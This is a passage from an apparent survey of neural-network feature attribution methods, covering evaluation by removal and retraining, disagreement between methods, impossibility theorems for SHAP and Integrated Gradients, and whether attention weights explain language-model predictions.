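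Gradients, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients did worse than the random ranking on every dataset and at every level of removal. SmoothGrad also did worse than random, and when applied to gradients or Integrated Gradients it did worse than a single map from the same method. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the unsquared scores.

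In the example network, SmoothGrad gave x1 an average slope of 0.1 at x1 = 0.1, because slopes of 1 and −1 nearly cancelled. Their squares are all 1, so SmoothGrad-Squared gives x1 a score of 1. It gives x2 a score of 0.25. VarGrad gives x1 a score of 0.99 but x2 a score of 0, because the slope for x2 is 0.5 in every noisy copy. VarGrad gives 0 to any feature that affects the output linearly, however steep the slope, so its success in ROAR cannot mean that it measures importance in general.

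### What the retrained network learns from

ROAR tests attributions from one network by training another. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. They checked the test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which contained the signal. When they removed the other 12 first without retraining, a linear model soon lost accuracy, as if those features were important. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features, so ROAR seemed to have detected that ranking the uninformative features first was wrong.

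The original model probably did use the 12 features, judging by the formula for the data. All 16 features contained the same noise, which was roughly ten times as large as the signal. If one feature is signal plus noise and another is noise alone, subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal. A model that does this relies on the second feature, even though that feature alone reveals nothing about the signal. After retraining, the model could cancel the noise using only the four informative features. Like retraining on tabular data, ROAR measures which inputs in a dataset contain information, and these can differ from the inputs the original network used.

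The retrained network can also learn from the shape and position of the removed area. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentioned this problem, and *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analyzed it in detail. Suppose a network is trained to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, and removing it leaves a blank patch on that side. The retrained network can infer the answer from the position of the patch, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

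Rong and colleagues describe this in terms of information. If C is the class, M is the mask that marks the removed pixels, x′ is the damaged picture and I is the amount of information that two things share, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side largely determines the accuracy that ROAR measures. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third is the information the mask adds once the damaged picture is known. If the holes have a fixed colour that occurs nowhere else, the picture reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all of the mask's information.

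Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each removed pixel with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which makes the mask hard to see. It also skips the retraining, which cuts computation by up to 99 percent. With ROAR, the ranking of attribution methods could change depending on whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first. ROAD made the rankings much more consistent.

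A random mask contains no information about the class, so leaks of this kind may partly explain why gradients did worse than random. Another bias may have helped the methods that scored best. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) ran ROAR on photographs of 200 bird species with two rankings that did not depend on any network. Accuracy was 62 percent after removing 90 percent of the pixels at random, but only 5 percent after removing a single random rectangle of the same total area.

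Removed pixels are easy to guess from their neighbours if they are scattered, but removing a rectangle can hide a whole object, such as a bird. Blurring an attribution map clumps its high scores together, which improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Blurring cannot add information about the network, so a better result does not prove that the map describes the network better. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels.

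ROAR is therefore weak evidence both against gradients and Integrated Gradients and for VarGrad. Researchers have adopted ROAD as a partial remedy. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it to deal with information leaking through the mask, and adds measures of how well a map covers the object. Those measures don't require removing anything from the input, but they assume that the network relies on the object.

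### Planted faults and human judges

Researchers can also get a known answer by deliberately building a fault into a network, as LIME's developers did with the wolves in snow. In a 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images in which every bird appeared against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network could tell empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97 percent accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

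They compared the maps of 15 methods with two versions of the right answer. The first gave all the importance to the background. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on this version, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08. The second weighted the background by the attributions it received when there was no animal in front of it. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on this version, but this test is generous because each method's own output helped define the right answer. Still, the maps showed that the background mattered.

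People used this evidence less than one might hope. In the same paper, 54 participants played quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each network for sale. The table gives the median ratings for three of the networks.

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
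|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants said that the maps for the network that relied on backgrounds did not highlight what they had expected, but some still recommended the network. When Integrated Gradients produced the maps, this network received the same median rating as the network without a fault. Participants rejected the network with wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

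The husky experiment was more encouraging, since most of the students mentioned the snow after seeing LIME's explanations. These explanations showed a few patches of the photograph, which may be easier to read than a grainy map. The students also only had to say what the classifier was using, while deciding whether to sell a network requires judging how much its reliance on backgrounds matters. Adebayo and colleagues cite another study in which LRP improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them limited help in predicting its output on new pictures.

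Attribution maps did little to help find wrong labels in the training data. When Adebayo and colleagues trained one network with the correct label for a picture and another with the wrong one, the two maps looked much alike, with similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. The maps may still be accurate, because a network can use the same parts of a dog whether it was trained to label it a dog or a bird, and a map of those parts does not show which label is right.

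### When methods disagree

People often run several attribution methods on the same prediction and hope they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. They minded when the methods had different top features, put them in a different order or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales.

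Krishna and colleagues measured all of these for LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. One dataset had seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and a neural network used them to predict whether COMPAS, a commercial risk score, rated each defendant as high or low risk. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the 11 top words in the same position. Agreement on photographs depended on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored large patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

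Some of this follows from the definitions. On the tabular data, gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups disagreed with each other. Gradients and SmoothGrad estimate a feature's effect, while the other two estimate its contribution. The example network produces the same kind of disagreement at x1 = 1 and x2 = 3:

| Method | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
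|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | 1 | 1.5 |
| SHAP | −1 | 1.5 |
| LIME, all cases counted equally | 0 | 0.5 |

The gradient ranks x1 first and Integrated Gradients ranks x2 first. SHAP gives x1 a negative score because |x1| is below its average of 2. All the scores are correct, so disagreement alone does not show that a method has failed.

Users need to know what each method measures, and many seem not to. Krishna and colleagues showed another 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. In 68 percent of their answers, they said the two mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67 percent of the time it was offered and gradient times input 7 percent. Common reasons for choosing a method were its theory or how recent it was, a match with their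 own intuition, and the habit of using LIME or SHAP for tabular data.

According to the paper's summary, in 86 percent of responses participants relied on arbitrary rules or had no way to resolve disagreements. That is 12 of the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work. Choosing the explanation that matches intuition is particularly worrying because it tends to hide the unexpected faults that people use these methods to find.

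One response is to train networks on which the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement to the training objective but does not address whether the explanations are right. This spares users a confusing choice between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be misleading, as two edge detectors would, since neither depends on the network.

Sarpong and Commey want the assumptions out in the open instead. Their July 2026 survey traces much of the disagreement to five choices that papers often leave unstated:

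- what it means for a feature to be absent,
- the baseline,
- the path from the baseline to the case,
- which altered cases count as the neighbourhood,
- what quantity a backward pass has to conserve.

In the table above, SHAP and Integrated Gradients differ in their baselines, and LIME gives zero because its neighbourhood is wide. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually the wrong question, and they cite an impossibility proof by Bilodeau and colleagues as a reason to expect some unavoidable disagreement. Reporting the assumptions with the scores, as they recommend in their checklist, would explain disagreements like the one in the table. It would not fix Guided Backprop, because its rule is already public and its maps still miss changes in the later layers.

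### Fragile methods and fragile networks

Several studies have found that a barely visible change to a picture can produce a very different map even when the predicted class stays the same, and they usually treat this as a flaw in the attribution method. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that the cause may be the network. A network can respond quite differently to two pictures that look alike to a person, and an accurate map should change when the network's response does. When they added random noise of up to 0.05 to a picture's pixel values, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85 percent.

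Kiourti and colleagues therefore count two pictures as similar only if the network also gives them nearly the same class score. This excludes cases where the attributions changed because the prediction changed. For each picture, they train a second network, called a generator, to produce similar pictures, and they measure how much the attributions differ on average.

The new measure does not completely separate the method from the network. The example network outputs 0.6 at both (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1). The gradient for x1 jumps from 1 to −1, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives x1 a score of 0.1 at both points. The gradient would count as fragile under the new measure, but it is exactly right, because the network has a sharp bend between the two points. An uninformative method can also be perfectly stable, for example if it gives every pixel the same score.

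### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. Its examples include saliency maps that still look plausible after the network's weights are randomized, and similar results for methods that study internal features.

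In the paper's demonstration, an untrained language model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and some of its internal measurements were significantly correlated with whether a review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these false positives, but it does not catch other results that are well above chance yet no larger than what a random network produces.

The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a margin of error, and to check whether the trained network's result stands out from those of many untrained networks of the same design. Sundararajan and Taly had in effect done this in 2018, when they compared their correlation for Integrated Gradients with the one that random numbers produce. Such a comparison also addresses part of Binder and colleagues' complaint, because it does not require the maps of random networks to have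 nothing in common. Networks with only some layers randomised, or saved halfway through training, can serve as comparisons for narrower claims.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this test "a low bar" and distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can go wrong. The attribution examples above include three of them. KernelSHAP's scores vary from run to run, which is an estimation error. LIME's flat line through the whole of |x1| is an explanation of the wrong form. Reading a SHAP value of zero as proof that the network ignores x1 confuses what SHAP measures with whether the network uses x1.

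The remaining fault, which the paper describes as the deepest, is that incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well. For x1·x2, the scores add up to the output whether the two inputs share the credit equally or x2 gets all of it. Both sets of scores can be calculated exactly, and both would differ clearly from the scores for a random network. More data or computing power would not help to choose between them.

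## What attribution provably cannot do (2019 to 2026)

More samples or a better rule for the backward pass can fix some faults of attribution methods, but other faults are mathematical limits. Since 2019, several papers have proved that certain properties people want from importance scores cannot occur together, or that the scores do not determine the answers to some questions about a network. Each proof rests on assumptions about the model or the method, so its result may not apply where those assumptions fail.

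### One score too few

In 2019, Srinivas and Fleuret gave an early proof for models made of linear pieces, such as ReLU networks, in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. The proof considers two properties, completeness and weak dependence. Completeness is looser here than before, requiring only that some fixed formula recover the output from the scores and the input, even if the scores don't add up to the output. Weak dependence requires the scores to stay the same wherever the network follows a single linear formula, because the network treats all inputs in that region alike. The gradient has this second property.

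No method can have both properties for every such model, and the reason is a matter of counting. With D features, a linear formula has D weights and a constant, which makes D + 1 numbers, while a list of attributions has only D. Some pairs of different formulas must therefore get identical scores. But if the scores and the input determined the output, two formulas with the same scores would give the same output throughout the region, and they would then be the same formula. (Strictly, the counting works only if the scores vary continuously with the weights. Otherwise one could hide two numbers in one by interleaving their digits.)

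For example, suppose we change |x1| in the example network to |x1 − 1|. At (2, 1), both versions have the gradient (1, 0.5), but the original outputs 2.5 and the changed version outputs 1.5. The difference is constant near this point, so it does not appear in the gradient.

Integrated Gradients is complete, so it has to give up weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret take a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both inputs are at most 1, and 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1. With a baseline of zeros, the scores are:

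| Case | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

The ranking reverses even though the same formula applies to all three cases and the output is always three times as sensitive to x1. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counter-intuitive, but the scores correctly describe how the output rose from zero.

The theorem's conflict does not arise in the original example network because its linear formulas have no constant terms, so multiplying the gradient by the input recovers the output exactly. The same is true of any ReLU network whose units have no constant terms. The conflict also does not arise when the case and the baseline lie on the same linear piece.

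For other ReLU networks, one can give the constants scores of their own:

output = Σ (slope for each input × input) + Σ (slope for each constant × constant)

These slopes and products, which Srinivas and Fleuret call full-gradients, satisfy both properties. But in the saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the constant outside the ReLU gets the entire output of 1 and x gets nothing. The scores add up to the output, but they don't show how important x is. In convolutional networks, the constants act at particular positions in the image, so their scores can be laid over the pixels and added up. The resulting map has one score per pixel again, and the theorem applies to it.

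### Behaviour near an input

People often read attributions as answers to "what if" questions, such as whether a higher income would have helped a rejected applicant or whether a hospital's network responds to a watermark on an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure. The paper proves that such conclusions may be no better than guesses.

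Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness has its usual strict meaning, but linearity is narrower than in the axioms for Integrated Gradients. It requires only that, if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions, so the two are compatible. The theorem limits what users can learn from a method that satisfies them.

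In a model that is a sum of separate functions, the two conditions together fix the score:

score of x1 = f1(x1) − average of f1 over the baseline

The following three networks show why this is a problem. The case is (2, 1) and the baseline is the whole dataset.

| Network | Output | SHAP values of x1 and x2 | Effect of raising x1 slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|x1\| + 0.5·x2 | 2.5 | 0, 0.5 | Output rises |
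| 2 + 0.5·x2 | 2.5 | 0, 0.5 | No change |
| 4 − \|x1\| + 0.5·x2 | 2.5 | 0, 0.5 | Output falls |

In each network, the part that depends on x1 (or the constant that replaces it) equals 2 at this case and averages 2 over the data, so the SHAP values alone cannot distinguish the networks.

The proof constructs such networks to order. It fixes the behaviour near the case, attaches a straight line further away, and tilts the line until the score takes any chosen value. For example, let f1 equal x1 when x1 is above 1, and 1 + β·(x1 − 1) when it is below. Its average over the data is 1.5625·(1 − β), so the SHAP value at x1 = 2 is

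2 − 1.5625·(1 − β) = 0.4375 + 1.5625·β

With β = −0.28 the score is 0, and with β = −6.68 it is −10. With either value, the output rises by one for each unit increase in x1 everywhere near the input being explained. For Integrated Gradients with a single baseline, the construction adjusts the function at the baseline instead.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a statistical test. The user has a hypothesis about the network, say that its output rises with x1 near the case, and an alternative, say that it falls. After looking at the attributions, the user either keeps the hypothesis or rejects it. Specificity is the probability of keeping the hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both are taken for the least favourable network. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always rejecting gives a specificity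 of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. For any decision based on a complete and linear method,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

and guessing already achieves a total of 1. The reason is that the construction supplies one network that fits the hypothesis and one that fits the alternative, both with the same scores. Whatever the user decides for one, the user also decides for the other.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood of the case, as a black image or a training set usually does. The class of models must also contain the constructed functions, which is true of ReLU networks but not of linear regressions, whose behaviour the scores do reveal. For SHAP, the proof covers only the version that draws absent features independently of the present ones. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result when the draws are conditional on the present features,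 but leave it to future work.

The gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. In the three networks above, the slopes for x1 are 1, 0 and −1, all correct. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always be used to determine whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. For larger changes it can also fail, as it does in the example network once x1 changes sign.

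### Experiments with trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether training produces networks like those in the worst-case theorem. They trained ten networks from different random seeds on each of five tabular datasets (wine, credit, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone) and three small-image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10), and computed attributions for 20 test cases. To find the correct answers, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10 percent of its range and recorded the output. One task was to tell from the attribution whether raising or lowering the feature gave the higher output on average. The other was to tell whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

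SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with the average case as its baseline than with every feature at its minimum, but both versions were often near chance. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to chance on images.

Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks for tabular data are often simple enough for a slope to be a good guide. The result for images is harder to interpret because it concerns single pixels, and a slight change to one pixel may barely affect a confident network. When they tried changes of less than 1 percent of the range, rounding left the computed output unchanged. The tabular experiments are therefore better evidence against SHAP and Integrated Gradients, since other methods succeeded on the same questions.

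### Querying the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the network directly. Running the example network at x1 = 2 and x1 = 3 gives outputs of 2.5 and 3.5, so no attribution is needed to see that this change in x1 raises the output.

Testing many possible changes to several features takes more work. The simplest method is to try random combinations and report an effect if any of them changes the output. It never reports an effect that is absent, but it can miss one:

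probability of a miss = (1 − (2ε / (L·δ))^p)^n

Here p is the number of features, δ is how far each feature may move, ε is the smallest effect worth finding, L is the steepest slope the network can have, and n is the number of queries. Suppose a watermark covers ten pixels, each may change by 5 percent, and the smallest effect worth finding is a 1 percent change in the output. If L is 1, a random combination has about a one in 9,500 chance (0.4¹⁰) of revealing the effect. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 queries give a sensitivity of over 90 percent.

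That estimate is optimistic. The formula assumes that the largest effect lies well inside the tested range. If the effect lies at the edge, random combinations are less likely to come close to it. The number of queries also grows exponentially with the number of pixels. By the same formula, 20 pixels would take about 200 million queries, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no strategy can do much better in the worst case. Direct querying is thus a good way to check a few suspected features, but not to choose them from an image's thousands of pixels. A gradient map may still be useful for that.

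### Irrelevant features with high scores

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines a feature's relevance to a classifier's prediction using sufficient sets of features. A set is sufficient if fixing its features at their current values guarantees the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any of its features breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

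Their example has three features that are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model returns x2 if x1 is 1, and x3 if x1 is 0. For the case (1, 0, 1) it returns 0, and x1 and x2 alone guarantee this, so x3 is irrelevant. Yet the exact SHAP value of x3 is 1/8, because SHAP also averages over inputs where x1 is 0, and the model uses x3 for those. Amoukou and Brunel's switching model gave credit to an unused feature for the same reason. For the case (1, 1, 1), all three features are relevant, but x1 has a SHAP value of 0 because contributions of 1/24 and −1/24 cancel.

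Huang and Marques-Silva then searched through functions of three and four yes-or-no features and found some in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends these counterexamples, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant feature can have the largest score.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an even smaller example. The model outputs 1 whenever x1 is 1. When x1 is 0, it outputs 1.5 if x2 is 1 and −0.5 if x2 is 0. At (1, 1), x1 = 1 is enough to guarantee the output, so changing x2 alone has no effect. The average output is 0.75. Learning x1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, while learning it second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. These two changes average to 0, so x1 gets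 a SHAP value of 0, and x2 gets the entire 0.25 difference between the model's output and the average.

These scores correctly divide the prediction's difference from the average among the features, but they do not show which features guarantee the prediction. Users who read a zero as "does not matter" want to know the latter. In the example network, x1 likewise has a SHAP value of zero, yet holding only x2 at 1 does not guarantee an output of 2.5.

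The proposed correction keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the expected output with a v(S) that is 1 if the features in S are sufficient and 0 if they are not. A feature then scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant. In the two-feature model, x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. In the three-feature model at (1, 1, 1), the scores are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes replacements for v and a simple modification of the SHAP software, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses a version that only requires deciding whether a set is sufficient.

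The correction takes a lot of computation because sufficiency is a claim about every possible input. For one class of logical circuits, algorithms can compute exact SHAP values quickly, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. Huang and Marques-Silva used this result in 2023 to argue that a corrected score would probably be slow to compute.

For a network with a continuous output, the user must also choose a tolerance, since hardly any set of features guarantees exactly the same output. In the example network at (2, 1), a tolerance of 1 makes both features necessary, and each scores ½. With a tolerance of 2.2, x2 alone is sufficient, so it scores 1 and x1 scores 0. With a tolerance of 3, either feature is sufficient, and each scores ½ again. The corrected score no longer depends on a comparison with an average case, but it does depend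 on the tolerance, which can change the ranking just as much.

### Rankings that change on retraining

All these results concern a fixed network. If it is retrained from a different random seed, it may predict equally well, but the ranking of its features may change. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if it follows the order of the scores in the model, stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

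"Complete" here does not mean that the attributions add up to the prediction. "Faithful" is also weaker than usual, because it only requires the ranking to agree with the scores, whether or not the scores describe the network well. The paper's introduction adds to the confusion by wrongly summarising the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both properties.

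For the proof, suppose x2 is a copy of x1 and the target is x1. One network outputs x1 and another outputs x2, so both are always right. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, say x1. If the ranking is stable, x1 also comes first for the second network. But x2 has the higher score in that network, so the ranking is not faithful to it.

The same argument works for any two features that equally good models rank in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues call the existence of such models the Rashomon property. They proved the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the core result needs no other assumption. Because the result follows almost directly from this property, its practical importance depends on how often the property holds.

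Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found instability in 52 of them, or 68 percent. For each dataset, they trained 20 XGBoost models, which are built from decision trees and are not neural networks, and compared the features' average absolute SHAP values. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10 percent of the models ranked the two in the less common order. By this standard, 12 of the 34 datasets with fewer than 20 features were unstable, compared with 40 of the 43 with 20 or more. A dataset with many features has many pairs, and a single unstable pair is enough to count it as unstable, so the survey does not show that most of a typical ranking is unreliable.

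A separate experiment used neural networks on a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements of cell nuclei. Of the 435 pairs of features, 87 percent were unstable across 20 networks, compared with 37 percent for XGBoost. The SHAP values for the networks were estimates, so sampling might have caused some of the instability. Caraker and colleagues checked this by explaining one fixed network 20 times, and only 11 percent of the pairs were unstable. Retraining therefore caused most of the instability, but this is one dataset. Differences between the test cases may also have contributed. In the main XGBoost experiment, using the same test cases for every model reduced the unstable share from 37 to 23 percent.

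The consequences can be serious for individuals. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and several correlated kinds of income, the main reason for rejection differed among 25 XGBoost models for 43 percent of the rejected applicants. The most common switch was between salary and bonus.

Correlation alone does not make feature rankings unstable. In a set of 32,581 real loans, three pairs of features had correlations of 0.5 or more, but the order within each pair was stable because one feature was clearly more important. Even independent features can swap ranks if they are about equally important, as x1 and x2 are in the example network by SHAP's global score.

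Using the same random seed every time, or a training algorithm without randomness, would make the ranking repeatable. Caraker and colleagues count this as a way around the theorem, but warn that new data or different settings can produce a model with another ranking. A training algorithm with a built-in preference among features also gets around the theorem, but that preference decides part of the ranking in advance.

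### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, a method that averages feature scores across many retrained models. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models lowered the rate at which pairs of correlated features swapped ranks from 18.7 to 3.7 percent. If two features play the same role, their average scores converge, and the method should report a tie. It therefore gives up completeness, the requirement that every pair be ranked. In practice, DASH uses a statistical test to decide whether a remaining difference is large enough to report.

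The number of models needed depends on how close the two features are:

number of models ≈ 2.71 · σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the difference between their average scores and σ is how much that difference varies from model to model. This keeps the rate of reversals at about 5 percent. In the breast cancer data, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and Δ is only about 0.15·σ, so the formula asks for 120 models. With 25 XGBoost models, the averaged order still flipped in 30 percent of comparisons. Caraker and colleagues report no flips with 50, but they had trained only 50 models for this test, so there was probably nothing left to vary.

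Training dozens of models is easy for small tables but infeasible for the largest networks. A more basic limitation is that the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, while a bank makes its decisions with one model. If that model relies on salary and ignores bonus, ranking them as tied explains its decisions poorly. To examine a model in use, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting its own scores next to the averaged ranking, with a warning that the model's scores are unstable. The average is more useful to a scientist who wants to know which measurements predict a disease, because a result that depends on the random seed is weak evidence about the disease.

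### What worst-case theorems leave open

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues defines specificity and sensitivity as minimums over every network that fits the hypothesis. A method that is right for 99 percent of trained networks could still have a minimum of zero. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, but only experiments can show how often the scores mislead people. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved one result about averages, for a simple family of curves with random coefficients. With a suitable baseline, the sign of the score differed from the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time.

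Their experiments covered two tasks, both about small changes to a single feature. Poor results on these tasks are not evidence against using SHAP for the task that defines its scores, such as explaining how an insurance quote came to be above average.

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that the goals of interpretability "are not impossible to achieve". They ask researchers to define the task first and then look for a method that solves it directly. Several existing methods come close to this by searching for the smallest or most informative mask that changes an image's classification. In experiments, these methods do better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients on many tasks, but nobody has yet established mathematically when they are reliable.

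## Finding what mattered in language models (2019 to 2026)

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts one token at a time. To write an answer, it adds each predicted token to the text and runs again. Its features are the tokens of the prompt, which can number in the thousands. To score their importance, researchers must first decide which output to explain, what it means for a word to be absent, and how many runs of the model are practical.

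The simplest output to explain is the probability of one next token. For a longer passage, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use the probability that the model writes the whole passage:

log p(passage) = log p(first token) + log p(second token, given the first) + …

Some researchers start from a passage the model has already written and give a sentence in the prompt a high score if the model would have been much less likely to write the same words without it. The score does not show what the model would have written instead, or whether the sentence supports the passage, since a model can draw on a source and misread it. Other researchers explain the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for two candidate answers, which cancels any arbitrary shift common to both.

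Deleting a word shifts the words after it and can break the grammar. Replacing it with a blank token keeps the other words in place. Cohen-Wang and colleagues leave the text unchanged and stop the model from reading the token in any layer. All three methods can give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. They are also slow, because removing each token of a 1,000-token prompt once takes 1,000 extra runs, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of kept and removed tokens.

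### Attention weights

Attention weights cost nothing extra, because the model computes them during every prediction. An attention layer gives each token a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and passes on a weighted average of the tokens' internal vectors:

result = α₁·h₁ + α₂·h₂ + … + αₙ·hₙ

A large attention weight need not mean a large contribution, even though attention weights look like the built-in measure that other networks lack, at least for single predictions. If h₁ is 0.1 and h₂ is 5, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give contributions of 0.09 and 0.5. The vectors may also contain information about other words by the time attention combines them. If this mixing has made h₁ and h₂ both equal to 2, any pair of attention weights gives the same result.

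Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention in BiLSTMs. These older networks read a text forwards and backwards before a single attention layer. They first compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. On IMDb film reviews, the average rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletion, where 1 means the same order. On messages about hockey and baseball, it was about 0.1. Gradients and deletion generally agreed better with each other than with attention. In a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation with gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65. This fits the explanation that BiLSTMs mix the words together.

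Next, they shuffled the attention weights of trained networks, leaving everything else alone. Many predictions hardly changed, even when one word had held most of the weight. Finally, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the network attended to "waste", but moving the attention to "was" gave the same prediction. Diabetes diagnosis was a partial exception. When the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, moving attention away from a few telling words in the hospital notes did change the prediction.

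Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but objected to their search for alternative attention weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace chose the weights separately for each text and had not shown that any network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it is not the only one.

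Their first experiment gave every word the same weight. On two news datasets this barely lowered performance, so shuffling the weights there could not have shown much. They then successfully trained complete networks to match the original predictions while attending to different words. On IMDb, the new network performed as well as the original, and its predicted probabilities differed by only 0.014 on average, although its attention was quite different.

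They also used the attention weights to guide a simpler model that processed each word in isolation. The table gives its F1 score, a measure of classification performance where 1 is perfect.

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.700 |

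The original weights were the most useful on these datasets, so attention picks out informative words. On a fourth task, classifying anemia, the altered weights did just as well. But the words that help another model are not necessarily the ones the first network relied on, and tests that retrain a network have the same problem. The imitation networks are better evidence on whether attention shows what a network relied on, and they support Jain and Wallace. If two networks make nearly the same predictions with different attention, the weights depend on how a network implements its function, as the scores from Garson's formula do.

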